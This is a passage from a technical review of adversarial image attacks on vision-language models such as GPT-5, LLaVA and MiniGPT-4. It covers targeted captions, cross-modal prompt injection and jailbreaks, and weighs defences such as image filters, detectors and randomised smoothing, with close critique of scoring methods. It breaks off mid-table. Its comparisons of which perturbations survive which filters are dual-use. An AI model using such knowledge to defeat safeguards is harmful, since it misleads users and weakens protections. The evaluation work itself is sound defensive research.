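Retention was 94–96%. To check whether the small differences could be chance, the researchers used the exact McNemar test, which suits paired results because it ignores every image whose outcome stayed the same. If the filter has no overall effect, each image that did change is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. With $b$ losses, $c$ gains and $n=b+c$, the two-sided p-value is

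$$p=\min\left(1,\;2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}\right).$$

For area resampling, $b=3$ and $c=2$, so the sum is (1 + 5 + 10)/32 = 0.5 and the p-value is 1. The other four filters also give a p-value of 1.

The test could have detected a fairly modest effect, though a p-value of 1 doesn't prove that the filters do nothing. Losing six of the original successes (9%) and gaining none would have given p = 0.03. The filters probably failed because they remove fine detail, which the shrinking removes anyway.

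ScaleGuard, the detector that compares the image at several sizes, did much better. The researchers set its thresholds using 30 of the 100 images and tested it on the other 70, where it cut successful attacks from 43 to 17. With the detector in place, 26 attacks stopped succeeding and none started (p = 0.00000003). It rejected none of the 70 matching clean images, which is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 4%. After the researchers retrained the attack once on images that had got past the detector, ScaleGuard cut successes on 40 new images from 17 to 6.

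The rule for judging success affected the success rate as much as the defence did. With a stricter judge that required an exact match, the success rate on the 70 images without a defence dropped from 61.4% to 15.7%, and ScaleGuard reduced it further to 5.7%.

The amount of shrinking mattered even more. In the main experiment, with 300 images and four commercial models, the attacks' average success rate was 58.75% when images were shrunk to 64×64 pixels, 17.68% at 128×128 and 5.60% at 336×336. A service that shrinks images less would avoid most of these attacks without any filter.

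## Captions from GPT-4o and GPT-5 after eight image filters

The scoring rule matters just as much when a model describes a picture in its own words. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) ran adversarial images through eight filters and asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to describe them. The attacker wanted the models to describe a different picture, such as elephants instead of a pizza. On GPT-5, the attack succeeded 94% of the time without a filter and 90–96% of the time after JPEG compression. Averaging neighbouring pixels cut the success rate to 56%.

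A caption counted as a success if GPT-4o rated its similarity to a description of the target picture at 0.3 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a cut-off of 0.7, fewer than half of the attacks on GPT-5 in the paper's main test would have counted as successes, even without a filter. The filter results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the captions were scored.

### Similarity to the original and to the target

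Suppose the original picture shows sunflowers and the attacker wants the model to describe a bird. A tester can compare the model's answer with a description of the sunflowers or with the attacker's text about the bird. When the attack works, similarity to the original falls and similarity to the target rises. When a filter undoes the attack, both should move back. If a paper reports only "semantic similarity" without saying which comparison it used, readers can't tell whether a drop means the attack is working or failing.

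One score can also change without the other. If the model describes the sunflowers as a bowl of fruit, the answer is wrong but no closer to a description of the bird.

Some captions mix details from the real picture with details from the attacker's target. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) added random noise to finished adversarial images. Before they added noise to one picture of sunflowers, the model's caption described a red and black bird on a tree branch. With a little noise, the caption described the bird sitting on a sunflower. With more noise, it described a painting of three sunflowers and didn't mention a bird. To calculate a success rate, researchers have to count the mixed caption as either a success or a failure.

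### The floor under embedding scores

Zhao and colleagues scored answers with the text half of CLIP. The "CLIP score" in the tests of colour changes and generated edits involved at least one image, but here it compares two texts. If $g$ is the text encoder, $r$ the model's response and $t$ the target text, the score is the cosine similarity

$$s(r,t)=\frac{g(r)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert g(r)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}.$$

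A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction, but unrelated texts usually score well above 0. Zhao and colleagues gave each ImageNet photo a random target caption from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, so the target normally had nothing to do with the photo. Without any attack, the average scores of six open models were still between 0.39 and 0.46, probably because captions of everyday scenes resemble each other even when they describe different things.

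The floor depends on the encoder. For LLaVA's answers to clean images it was 0.28 with one version of CLIP and 0.44 with two others. It also depends on the model that writes the answers, as the clean scores in *SGHA-Attack* show:

| Model | Score on clean images | Score on adversarial images | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.42 | 0.77 | 89.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.45 | 0.83 | 95.7% |
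| MiniGPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 95.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.29 | 0.57 | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.61 | 79% |

(The attack on GPT-4o could change pixel values by up to 16 out of 255, twice the limit for the other models.)

InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use the same image encoder and language model, and the attack hit its target equally often on both, but their scores differ by 0.19. This may be because MiniGPT-4 writes longer answers, with more text that doesn't match a one-line target.

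Subtracting the floor doesn't solve this. If $s_0$ is the clean score, the share of the remaining distance that the attack covers is

$$\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0},$$

which gives 69% for InstructBLIP and 47% for MiniGPT-4. The scale needs a ceiling as well as a floor. A tester could get one by showing the model the target picture itself and scoring that description.

Defence tables are easy to misread for the same reason. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*, alter an image so that the model answers a question the user never asked. A user might ask whether any cutlery is visible and get the name of an animal. Their similarity score is the cosine similarity between the response and the attacker's target text, calculated with a small sentence-embedding model, so it should rise when the attack works. They made the images in this table on one version of MiniGPT-4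 and tested them on several models:

| Model and image set | Defence | Attack success rate | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2), MS-COCO | None | 100% | 75.3% |
| | SmoothVLM | 0% | 37.4% |
| BLIP-2, MS-COCO | None | 96.1% | 65.7% |
| | SmoothVLM | 1.0% | 37.6% |
| BLIVA, ImageNet | None | 94.2% | 36.1% |
| | SmoothVLM | 1.9% | 19.4% |

SmoothVLM combines the model's answers to several randomly masked copies of the image. On MiniGPT-4 it stopped every attack, but similarity was still 37.4%. On BLIVA, an undefended attack that nearly always worked had a lower similarity, 36.1%. Similarity is therefore useful only when compared with the clean score for the same model and targets. On its own, the 37.4% could wrongly suggest that half the effect had survived.

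(The 1.0% is 0.98% in the original table. That fits one image in 102, but it can't come from the 500 images per dataset that the paper describes.)

### Judges and keywords

Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chain of Attack* that a rise in CLIP score from 40% to 45% doesn't show whether the attack worked, because the answer may have moved towards the target or only away from the original. They instead give GPT-4 three texts: the descriptions of the clean and adversarial images, and the target. GPT-4 awards 1 if the new description matches the target, 0.5 if it is unrelated to the original but misses the target, and 0 if the attack failed.

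The judge picks up effects that the CLIP score misses. On the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, the attack raised the CLIP score only from 44.3% to 45.8%, but the judge rated 24.3% of the answers as no longer related to the original picture.

The half points cause a problem of their own, though. Xie and colleagues define the success rate as the average of the judge's scores:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{judge}_i,\qquad \text{judge}_i\in\{0,\;0.5,\;1\}$$

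For the smaller LLaVA, the reported targeted success rate is 14.5%, and the "fooled" rate, which includes both full and half successes, is 28.4%. If the targeted rate counts each half success as half, then a share $a$ of full successes and a share $b$ of half successes satisfy $a+b/2=14.5\%$ and $a+b=28.4\%$, which gives $a=0.6\%$. Almost none of the answers would have matched the target, and nearly all of the targeted rate would come from answers that were wrong but didn't match it.

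*SGHA-Attack* takes its two success rates from the same source but evidently counts only full matches as targeted successes. It reports a 60.3% fooling rate and a 10.6% targeted success rate for the Chain of Attack method on LLaVA-NeXT. If it gave half points, the targeted rate would be at least 30%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also use a judge, but only for the comparison with the target. They give the attacked model the adversarial image and the target image, each with the prompt "Describe this image." GPT-4o then rates how similar the two descriptions are, and a score of 0.3 counts as success.

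Unlike the embedding scores, these ratings are close to zero for unrelated captions. Two older attacks that barely worked on five open models averaged 0.02 and 0.04, and they reached the 0.3 cut-off in only about 1–2% of cases. So although the cut-off is low, unrelated captions seldom reach it by chance.

The paper also uses a keyword test, in which GPT-4o decides how many of a target's three keywords the caption mentions or implies. This is easier to check by hand than a similarity rating, but it treats every keyword as equally informative, even though a caption can match a word like "grass" by chance. The weakest attacks in the paper matched at least one keyword in 3–8% of GPT-5's captions.

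### The filter results

For the filter test, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used 50 randomly chosen images. Their attack, VISTA, covers parts of an image one at a time to find which most affect a model's description. It then concentrates its changes on those parts, using eight image encoders that the attacker can inspect. One version probes the commercial model under attack, and another uses an open model as a stand-in. In the filter results, they don't specify which version made the images. Elsewhere in the paper, they usually limit the change to each pixel value to 16 out of 255.

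The last column for each model gives the share of captions with at least two of the three keywords.

| Filter | GPT-4o: success | Mean similarity | Two keywords | GPT-5: success | Mean similarity | Two keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 0.522 | 44% | 94% | 0.548 | 50% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 90% | 0.518 | 42% | 96% | 0.534 | 44% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 94% | 0.486 | 40% | 90% | 0.502 | 42% |
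| JPEG, quality 70 | 92% | 0.520 | 38% | 92% | 0.526 | 48% |
| Resize to 512 | 92% | 0.566 | 50% | 96% | 0.578 | 58% |
| Resize to 768 | 90% | 0.532 | 38% | 94% | 0.540 | 48% |
| Gaussian noise | 68% | 0.378 | 36% | 68% | 0.336 | 30% |
| Median | 78% | 0.386 | 30% | 64% | 0.308 | 26% |
| Averaging | 62% | 0.338 | 24% | 56% | 0.296 | 24% |

The two resizing tests are weak because they enlarge the paper's 224×224 pixel images to 512 or 768. Enlarging an image spreads the perturbation over more pixels but removes very little of it. Shrinking the images and then enlarging them again would have been more informative.

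Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that the attack survives JPEG because it doesn't depend only on fine detail. The size of the changes probably also matters. In the one example they analyse, most pixel values moved by about 15 steps, close to the limit. If such changes go up or down at random, the strength of each of the 64 patterns JPEG uses to represent a block typically shifts by about 15. At quality 70, JPEG rounds the strength of the flat pattern to a multiple of 10, so a shift of 15 mostly survives. It disappears only among the finer patterns, which JPEG rounds more coarsely.

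Averaging over a 3×3 window would shrink random changes of 15 steps to about 5, in coarse and fine patterns alike. The paper doesn't give the window sizes or the strength of the noise, so this explanation is only a guess. It is also incomplete, because the changes in that example weren't random. They formed patches that followed the butterfly's wings and the flower petals, and averaging does little to a patch whose pixels have all changed in the same way. That may be why more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

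### How much 50 images can show

Each of the 50 images accounts for 2 percentage points. The JPEG results differ from the unfiltered result by one or two images on GPT-5 and by up to three on GPT-4o.

A confidence interval makes this uncertainty visible. The textbook version for a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ images is $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which for 47 successes out of 50 runs from 87% to just over 100%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values:

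$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report Wilson intervals for their main results, which use 100 images per model, but not for the filters. For GPT-5 the intervals would be:

| Filter | Successes out of 50 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 94% | 84–98% |
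| JPEG, quality 80 | 45 | 90% | 79–96% |
| Gaussian noise | 34 | 68% | 54–79% |
| Median | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
| Averaging | 28 | 56% | 42–69% |

These intervals treat each row as a separate sample. If the researchers used the same 50 images throughout, as seems likely, the exact McNemar test is more suitable. The test uses the number of images that changed in each direction, which the paper doesn't give, but the totals limit what those numbers could be. Only three images failed on GPT-5 without a filter, so the median filter can have turned at most three failures into successes. With a net loss of 15, the largest possible p-value is 0.0015, from 18 losses and three gains. The same reasoning gives a p-value of at most 0.0002 for averaging.

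The median filter's effect on GPT-4o is less certain. A net loss of nine images gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.02, before correcting for the number of comparisons in the table.

The strongest evidence that JPEG has an effect is the net loss of three images on GPT-4o, but even if no image changed in the other direction, the p-value is 0.25. The order of the results also looks like chance. Quality 90 is the mildest of the three compression settings, but it had the lowest success rate on GPT-4o and the highest on GPT-5. Rewording the request for a description changed the success rate on unfiltered images by up to three points, nearly as much as JPEG did.

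Three filters clearly weakened the attack and the other five had no detectable effect, but the data don't establish an order among the three. Averaging is the best guess for the strongest filter because it came out lowest on both models, though on GPT-5 it was only six images ahead of noise. A modest JPEG effect is still possible, since the interval for quality 80 goes down to 79%.

### What the threshold hides

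A caption rated 0.9 and one rated 0.31 both count as successes, so a filter can weaken the effect a good deal before the success rate moves. In the main test, without filters, the success rate depended heavily on where the researchers drew the line. These figures are for the version of the attack that probes the target model:

| Model | 0.3 or more | 0.5 or more | 0.7 or more | 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
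| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

There is no such table for the filtered images, but the mean similarities limit what it could contain. After the averaging filter, GPT-5's 50 captions had a mean similarity of 0.296, or a total of 14.8. The 28 successes account for at least 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 of that, which leaves at most 6.4. Each caption that reached 0.7 would need at least another 0.4 of that remainder, so at most 16 of the 50 (32%) can have done so. For the median filter, the maximum is 14.

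The captions that still succeeded after the median filter also scored lower on average. Without a filter, the 47 successful captions on GPT-5 must have averaged at least 0.56, because the three failures each scored below 0.3. With the median filter, the 32 successes can't have averaged more than 0.48, even if every failure scored zero. The drop in success rate from 94% to 64% therefore understates the filter's effect.

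The median filter also cut the number of GPT-5 captions with at least two of the three keywords from 25 to 13, and the number with all three from 12 to 3. Without a filter, only half of the captions contained at least two keywords, even though the success rate was 94%.

Very small counts can be misleading, though. The number of GPT-4o captions with all three keywords rose from 4 without a filter to 10 with JPEG at quality 70 and 11 at quality 90. It's hard to see why compression would strengthen the attack. The models may word their captions differently between runs, and the judge may be inconsistent about what counts as "implied".

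The table also doesn't compare the captions with the original picture. After averaging, 22 of GPT-5's 50 captions fell below the threshold, and some of those may still have been wrong. In the *SGHA-Attack* tests on GPT-4o, which used no filter, 97% of the answers were unrelated to the original but only 79% matched the target, so 18% were wrong in a way the attacker hadn't planned. Scoring answers only against the target would count that 18% as failed attacks, even though they would misinform a user who wanted to know what was in the picture.

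A control using clean photos put through the same filters would help with this question too. If GPT-5 can't accurately describe an ordinary photo after averaging, a caption that misses the target isn't evidence that the filter stopped the attack. The control matters less for successful attacks, because blurring a photo of a pizza is unlikely by itself to produce a caption about elephants.

### The judge against human readers

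Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked the judge on 300 captions of unfiltered adversarial images, 100 each from GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three people voted on whether each caption matched the target, without seeing the judge's verdict. By majority vote, they counted 77.7% of the captions as successes, compared with the judge's 79.3%. The judge agreed with the majority on 93.7% of the captions.

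Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since both said "success" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Chance agreement here is 0.777 × 0.793 + 0.223 × 0.207, or about 0.66, which gives a high kappa of 0.81. On GPT-5 alone, agreement was 95% but kappa was only 0.64, because nearly every caption was a success, which put chance agreement at 86%.

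In the published totals, people rejected 67 captions, the judge rejected 62, and they disagreed on 19. The judge therefore accepted 12 captions that people rejected and rejected 7 that people accepted. It wrongly rejected 3% of the real successes and wrongly accepted 18% of the real failures.

This bias hardly affects the measured success rate of an attack that nearly always works, but it matters more when a filter is effective, because the judge can then count more failed attacks as successes. If the judge made the same kinds of mistakes on filtered images, the attack's 94% success rate against GPT-5 without a filter would correspond to about 96% by human judgement, and its 56% after averaging to about 48%, so averaging would have worked somewhat better than the table suggests.

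It's uncertain whether the error rates carry over. Captions of filtered images are more likely to be mixtures, like the bird on the sunflower, and people and judges are most likely to disagree about mixtures. The human check also included no captions from GPT-4o. In half of the filter test, GPT-4o rated its own captions. There's no sign that this distorted the results, but a second judge from another company would have been an easy precaution.

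### JPEG and colour reduction in other tests

JPEG compression weakened other attacks far more. At quality 75, slightly milder than the harshest setting in the GPT-5 test, it stopped most of the *SGHA-Attack* images that had worked on BLIP-2. When Yang and colleagues tested JPEG on their own attack, success on MS-COCO images fell from 90–100% to 6–13% across all five models.

The size of the perturbation explains part of the contrast. *SGHA-Attack* could change pixel values by at most 8 steps on the open models, and JPEG rounds away smaller changes more easily. But Yang and colleagues allowed around 16 steps, roughly the same as in the GPT-5 test, and also penalised fine detail in the perturbation, which should have made it harder for JPEG to remove.

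The number of models behind each attack may matter more. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy made their images with eight encoders at once, while Yang and colleagues used a single model for the images in this test. A pattern that works on eight encoders probably can't depend on very exact pixel values. The attacks also have different goals, and getting a model to answer the wrong question may be harder than getting it to describe the wrong picture. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't conclude that GPT-5 is less sensitive to JPEG than BLIP-2 is.

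Zhao and colleagues saved their adversarial images as PNG files, a lossless format, to avoid weakening the attack. Any test of JPEG should also start from losslessly saved images, or the images in the "unfiltered" row will already have undergone some lossy compression.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy cite feature squeezing as their benchmark, but their eight filters include only one of its three, the median filter. They did not test colour reduction or non-local means.

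Colour reduction would probably have done little. It was the weakest of the four defences against *SGHA-Attack*, even though that attack made smaller changes. On six commercial models, it only slightly weakened another attack with a limit of 16 steps.

Non-local means might have had even less effect at the strength used in feature squeezing, because random changes of 15 steps would make otherwise identical patches too different for the filter to average together. Both predictions would be easy to test.

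All eight filter results are static, meaning the attacker did not optimise the images against the filters. The 56% for averaging was measured on these 50 images. An attacker who had included the filter in the optimisation would probably have done better, because averaging is a fixed weighted sum with an exact gradient. In the 2017 tests on small images, the median filter didn't force an informed attacker to make larger changes.

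Yang and colleagues optimised each image on six views at once: the image itself and scaled, rotated, brightened, blurred and noisy versions of it. Small random rotations still cut the success rate from 100% to 23% on the model they had used to make the images. JPEG compression, which wasn't among the six views, cut it to 13%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 adversarial images by hand to the web versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which process images in ways the companies don't disclose, and report a success rate of 92%. The images came from the version of the attack that uses an open model as a stand-in, which averaged 79.3% on the same three models in the main test. Web processing is unlikely to have helped the attack that much. The researchers write that they "selected" the 100 images but give no rule for the selection, so they may have picked strong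 ones. The result shows that some of these images survive a commercial upload, but 92% is probably too high an estimate for the attack in general.

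## Randomised smoothing for models that answer in text

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, so it only works if the model gives the same answer more than once. A vision-language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about $10^{90}$ different 20-token answers, and it may describe 100 noisy copies of a photo in 100 different sentences. If each sentence were its own class, each class would get one vote and the method would abstain.

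Researchers have found two ways around this. One sorts the answers into classes before the vote, so the original theorem still applies. The other smooths the image encoder, the part of the model that turns the picture into numbers, and lets the model write a single answer. The second is much faster, but its guarantee covers only those numbers, so the answer could still change.

### Sorting the answers before the vote

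*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* adds a second language model as a sorter. In the simplest version, the sorter labels each answer harmful or harmless. In another, the vision-language model controls a robot and must choose from a fixed list of commands, such as opening the gripper, so the sorter only corrects typos. In the most general version, the sorter compares each new answer with the earlier ones and adds a vote to the one with the same meaning, or starts a new class if there is none.

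When a sorter puts each of the vision-language model's answers into one of two fixed classes, the model and sorter together act as an ordinary classifier, so the usual certified radius applies to the majority verdict. The certificate covers only changes to the image, so the user's text has to stay the same.

Some answers may be harmful even when the majority verdict is "harmless". For example, if 60% of the copies lead to refusals, the other 40% may lead to harmful answers. The smoothed system returns only the verdict, so a service still needs a rule for choosing what to show the user.

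The general version has a weaker basis, because its classes depend on the order of the answers. If "an animal on a beach" comes first, the sorter might put both "a dog on a beach" and "a cat on a beach" in the same class as it. If "a dog on a beach" comes first, "a cat on a beach" probably starts a new class. The theorem requires a rule that always assigns a given answer to the same class, and a fixed list of classes would provide one.

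The published procedure also uses the same copies to pick the winning class and to estimate its share, whereas Cohen and colleagues used a fresh set for the estimate. With two classes, reusing the copies at most doubles the chance of a false certificate, but the increase could be larger with many classes.

### When the sorter makes mistakes

Suppose a share $p$ of the answers really belongs to the winning class, and the sorter puts a share $\epsilon$ of each class in the wrong one. The share of votes it reports is then

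$$q = p(1-\epsilon)+(1-p)\epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

If 90% of the answers are harmless and the sorter is wrong 5% of the time, it labels 86% of them harmless. The formula recovers the 90%, which raises the radius from 0.54 to 0.64 at a $\sigma$ of 0.5. In practice, $q$ is a lower confidence bound from a limited number of copies, so the formula gives a lower bound on $p$.

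This correction requires the exact error rate. If a tester knows only that the sorter is wrong at most 5% of the time, using 5% could make the radius too large. For example, if the sorter is in fact perfect, a reported 86% needs no correction. The tester can instead use $q$ itself as a lower bound on $p$, which the paper's second theorem shows is valid as long as $q$ is above one half and $\epsilon$ is below one half.

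Both results assume that the sorter makes mistakes equally often in each direction, which may not be true of a safety judge. Suppose only 40% of the answers are harmless, and the sorter labels all of those correctly but misses 30% of the harmful ones. It then labels 58% of the answers harmless, and with enough copies the procedure certifies the wrong verdict. The certificate's guarantee that the sorter's majority won't change still holds, even though most of the answers are harmful.

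### How many copies the vote needs

The researchers tested this on LLaVA 1.6 with a published set of harmful requests, such as one for a tweet calling COVID-19 a hoax. They used a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and up to 10,000 copies per request. Another model, Gemma 2, sorted the answers.

They also estimate how much of the average radius remains when $n$ copies replace an unlimited number:

$$\frac{\bar R_n}{\bar R_\infty}\approx 1-\frac{1.64\,z}{\sqrt n}$$

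Here $z$ is 3.29 for the 0.1% error rate in this test. The formula assumes the winning class nearly always gets at least 70% of the votes. It predicts that the radius with 100 copies is 56% of the radius with 1,000 copies and 49% of the radius with 10,000 copies. The measured figures were about 60% and 50%.

On four A100 graphics processors, answering up to about 50 noisy copies took 1.6 seconds, roughly as long as a single answer, because the processors could handle them all at once. Answering 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took about 38. For one request, LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy copies, so there was no refusal to certify.

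The paper presents the method as provable protection against recent jailbreak attacks, but at this noise level, even a unanimous vote over 10,000 copies certifies a radius of only 1.60. Changing every value in a 224×224 image by one step out of 255 moves the image about that far, and attacks on these models often allow changes of 16 steps.

### Certifying image and text together

A safety filter can get a larger radius by requiring fewer votes for an "unsafe" verdict. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, did this for LLaVA-Guard, a model that judges whether an image and its accompanying text are safe. They used memes whose picture and text are each harmless alone but unsafe together. The attacker can change the picture and add tokens to the end of the text.

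If $p$ is the share of noisy copies that the filter calls unsafe and $\tau$ is the share it needs for an "unsafe" verdict, the radius for changes to the image alone is

$$R=\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big).$$

With a majority rule, $\tau$ is 0.5, so an input that half the copies flag gets a radius of zero. Delattre and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000. With a $\sigma$ of 1, the same input then gets a radius of 3.9. A lower $\tau$ increases the risk of false alarms. At the 1% error rate they use, four "unsafe" verdicts from 10,000 copies are enough to certify that an input is unsafe.

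Separate certificates for the image and the text can't be combined into a joint one, because an attacker can change both at once. The researchers therefore add noise to both and calculate the worst combination of changes. With one added token, the average certified image radius was 3.76, compared with 3.99 when only the image could change. The average certified number of added tokens was about three, and almost nothing could be certified with five or more. These averages cover 100 of the 400 memes, chosen because at least one method could certify them. Certifying one input took about 500 seconds.

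An adaptive attack on 20 examples didn't break any certificate. It raised the rate of "safe" verdicts to about 74% at the certified limits, but getting past the filter would have required a rate above 99.995%.

### Smoothing the image encoder

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) says that certification suits single components such as encoders, but that certifying the whole process up to the written answer remains difficult. In *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), Xia, Ding and colleagues certify only the encoder.

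Let $f(x)$ be the encoder's representation of the image $x$, scaled to length 1. The smoothed encoder averages this over noisy copies:

$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

The language model receives the average and writes one answer, so there is nothing to sort.

The certificate limits how far an attacker can turn the representation away from the clean one. It starts from a score for how well the encoder tolerates noise:

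$$S(x)=\tfrac12\Big(1+\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(f(x+\varepsilon),f(x))\big]\Big)$$

If $\Phi^{-1}(S(x))$ is larger than $\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$, then for any change $\delta$ of that length,

$$\cos\big(\hat f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S(x))-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)-1.$$

The proof follows the original theorem, with an average score in place of a share of votes:

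1. Fix the clean representation $f(x)$ and give every other image a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its representation points the same way.
2. Average that score over the noise. The attacker's change can lower $\Phi^{-1}$ of the average by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$, just as it can with a share of votes.
3. Convert the average score back into an inner product between $\hat f(x+\delta)$ and $f(x)$ by doubling it and subtracting 1.
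4. Divide by the length of $\hat f(x+\delta)$ to get the cosine. An average of unit vectors has length at most 1, so dividing can't lower a positive value. The condition on $\Phi^{-1}(S(x))$ makes sure that the value is positive.

For example, an average cosine of 0.9 under noise gives a score of 0.95. With a $\sigma$ of 0.5, a change of length 0.25 can't push the cosine below 0.75, and one of length 0.5 can't push it below 0.48.

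Ordinary encoders tolerate noise badly, so Xia and colleagues add a small denoising network before the encoder and another network after it to correct the representation. They call the pair a booster and leave the encoder itself unchanged. The table shows how often they could guarantee a cosine above 0.5 for the CLIP encoder, using 10,000 noisy copies per image:

| Noise | Booster | Change of length 0.25 | Change of length 0.5 | Average radius |
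|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ = 0.25 | No | 0.1% | 0% | 0.118 |
| | Yes | 63.0% | 0% | 0.267 |
| $\sigma$ = 0.50 | No | 2.6% | 0% | 0.101 |
| | Yes | 94.3% | 37.2% | 0.455 |

A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and the theorem does not guarantee that a caption survives a rotation that large. The guarantee extends to the output only when a simple rule picks the answer, such as choosing the closest of several stored vectors. On 50 ImageNet classes with a $\sigma$ of 0.5, this method certified 72.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, about the same as ordinary smoothing (73.3%).

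Smoothing worked much less well for matching photographs to captions. With CLIP and a $\sigma$ of 0.25, clean accuracy was 56.1%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was only 10.8%. Many captions have similar meanings, so a small change in the direction of the image's embedding can make the wrong caption the closest match.

### Captions and labels under attack

The researchers then tested two complete models, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, against three targeted attacks that could change pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. They used a $\sigma$ of 0.25 and only eight noisy copies per image. A caption counted as correct if a language-model judge rated its similarity to the clean caption at 0.5 or more. An attack counted as successful if the caption's similarity to the attacker's target was above 0.3.

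The table gives results for FOA, which they treat as the strongest of the three attacks. Each cell shows the figure without smoothing, then with smoothing and the booster.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions (100 images) | 92% → 92% | 1% → 65% | 94% → 6% |
| OpenFlamingo, captions (100 images) | 81% → 78% | 1% → 57% | 87% → 1% |
| LLaVA, classification (500 images) | 92.4% → 92.4% | 3.8% → 87.2% | 81.0% → 0.2% |
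| LLaVA, multiple-choice questions (100 pairs) | 54% → 54% | 22% → 43% | 22% → 0% |

Two encoders trained on adversarial images, FARE and TeCoA, did worse than smoothing on LLaVA's captions under the same attack. They reached 19% and 21% accuracy respectively, and both also lowered accuracy on clean images. When the attack could change pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, smoothing raised LLaVA's classification accuracy from 3.6% to only 35.2%, and the attack success rate was still 24.2%.

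With smoothing, accuracy on the attacked images was 65% and the attack success rate was 6%, so at least 29% of them produced captions that matched neither the original nor the attacker's target. Smoothing blocked the attacker's target caption much more often than it restored the correct one.

The unchanged clean accuracy is surprising, since noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.25 typically moves each colour value by about 64 steps. In the classification test, clean accuracy was identical with and without smoothing for the ordinary encoder, FARE and TeCoA. This could be because the clean tests ran without the noise. Images with added Gaussian noise may be a more realistic control. The smoothed LLaVA captioned 72% of those correctly, so the attack may have lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points and the noise by about 20.

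The certificate guarantees none of these results, because a change of 16 steps to every value of a 224×224 image is about 90 times as long as CLIP's average certified radius at this noise level. The cosine also doesn't predict well whether a caption is correct. Under FOA, the smoothed LLaVA had an average cosine of 0.59 and 65% correct captions, while TeCoA had a higher average cosine, 0.67, but only 21% correct captions.

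### Did the attack account for the noise?

Xia and colleagues describe a white-box attacker with full access to the encoder and the booster. This is a stronger test than a static one, but full access alone doesn't establish that the test was fully adaptive. In describing their setup, they say they ran each attack in its original best configuration, and they don't mention averaging the gradient over noise draws (EOT).

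Their tests of the encoder suggest that a better attack could do more damage. They attacked CLIP with the booster and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, using changes with an L2 norm of up to 8. Ordinary PGD left 79.8% of images with a cosine similarity above 0.5, but APGD, which adapts its step size, left only 5.4%. At a norm of 16, APGD left 0.6%. The captioning attacks could make larger changes and faced weaker noise, yet the average cosine similarity stayed near 0.6. The tests aren't directly comparable, because the captioning attacks pulled the representation towards a target instead of just away from the original.

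The matching classification test has a different problem. CLIP's accuracy under APGD stayed between 86% and 87% as the limit rose from 0.5 to 16, so the attack was probably optimising the wrong objective. It was designed to move the representation away from that of the clean image, whereas an attacker who wanted a wrong label would push it towards another class.

### Confidence scores before and after an adaptive attack

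*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026) describes an attack that changes how confident a model appears to be without changing its answer at all. A service that rejects low-confidence answers might then reject correct ones and accept wrong ones.

The researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect AUROC is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The attacker in this test knows which answers are correct, and lowers their confidence scores while raising those of the wrong answers. The attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

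The defence smoothed one confidence score, which a small network calculates from the model's internal activations. The static images came from an attack on the unsmoothed model. The adaptive attack averaged over eight noise draws at each step.

| Model and question set | $\sigma$ | Clean | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
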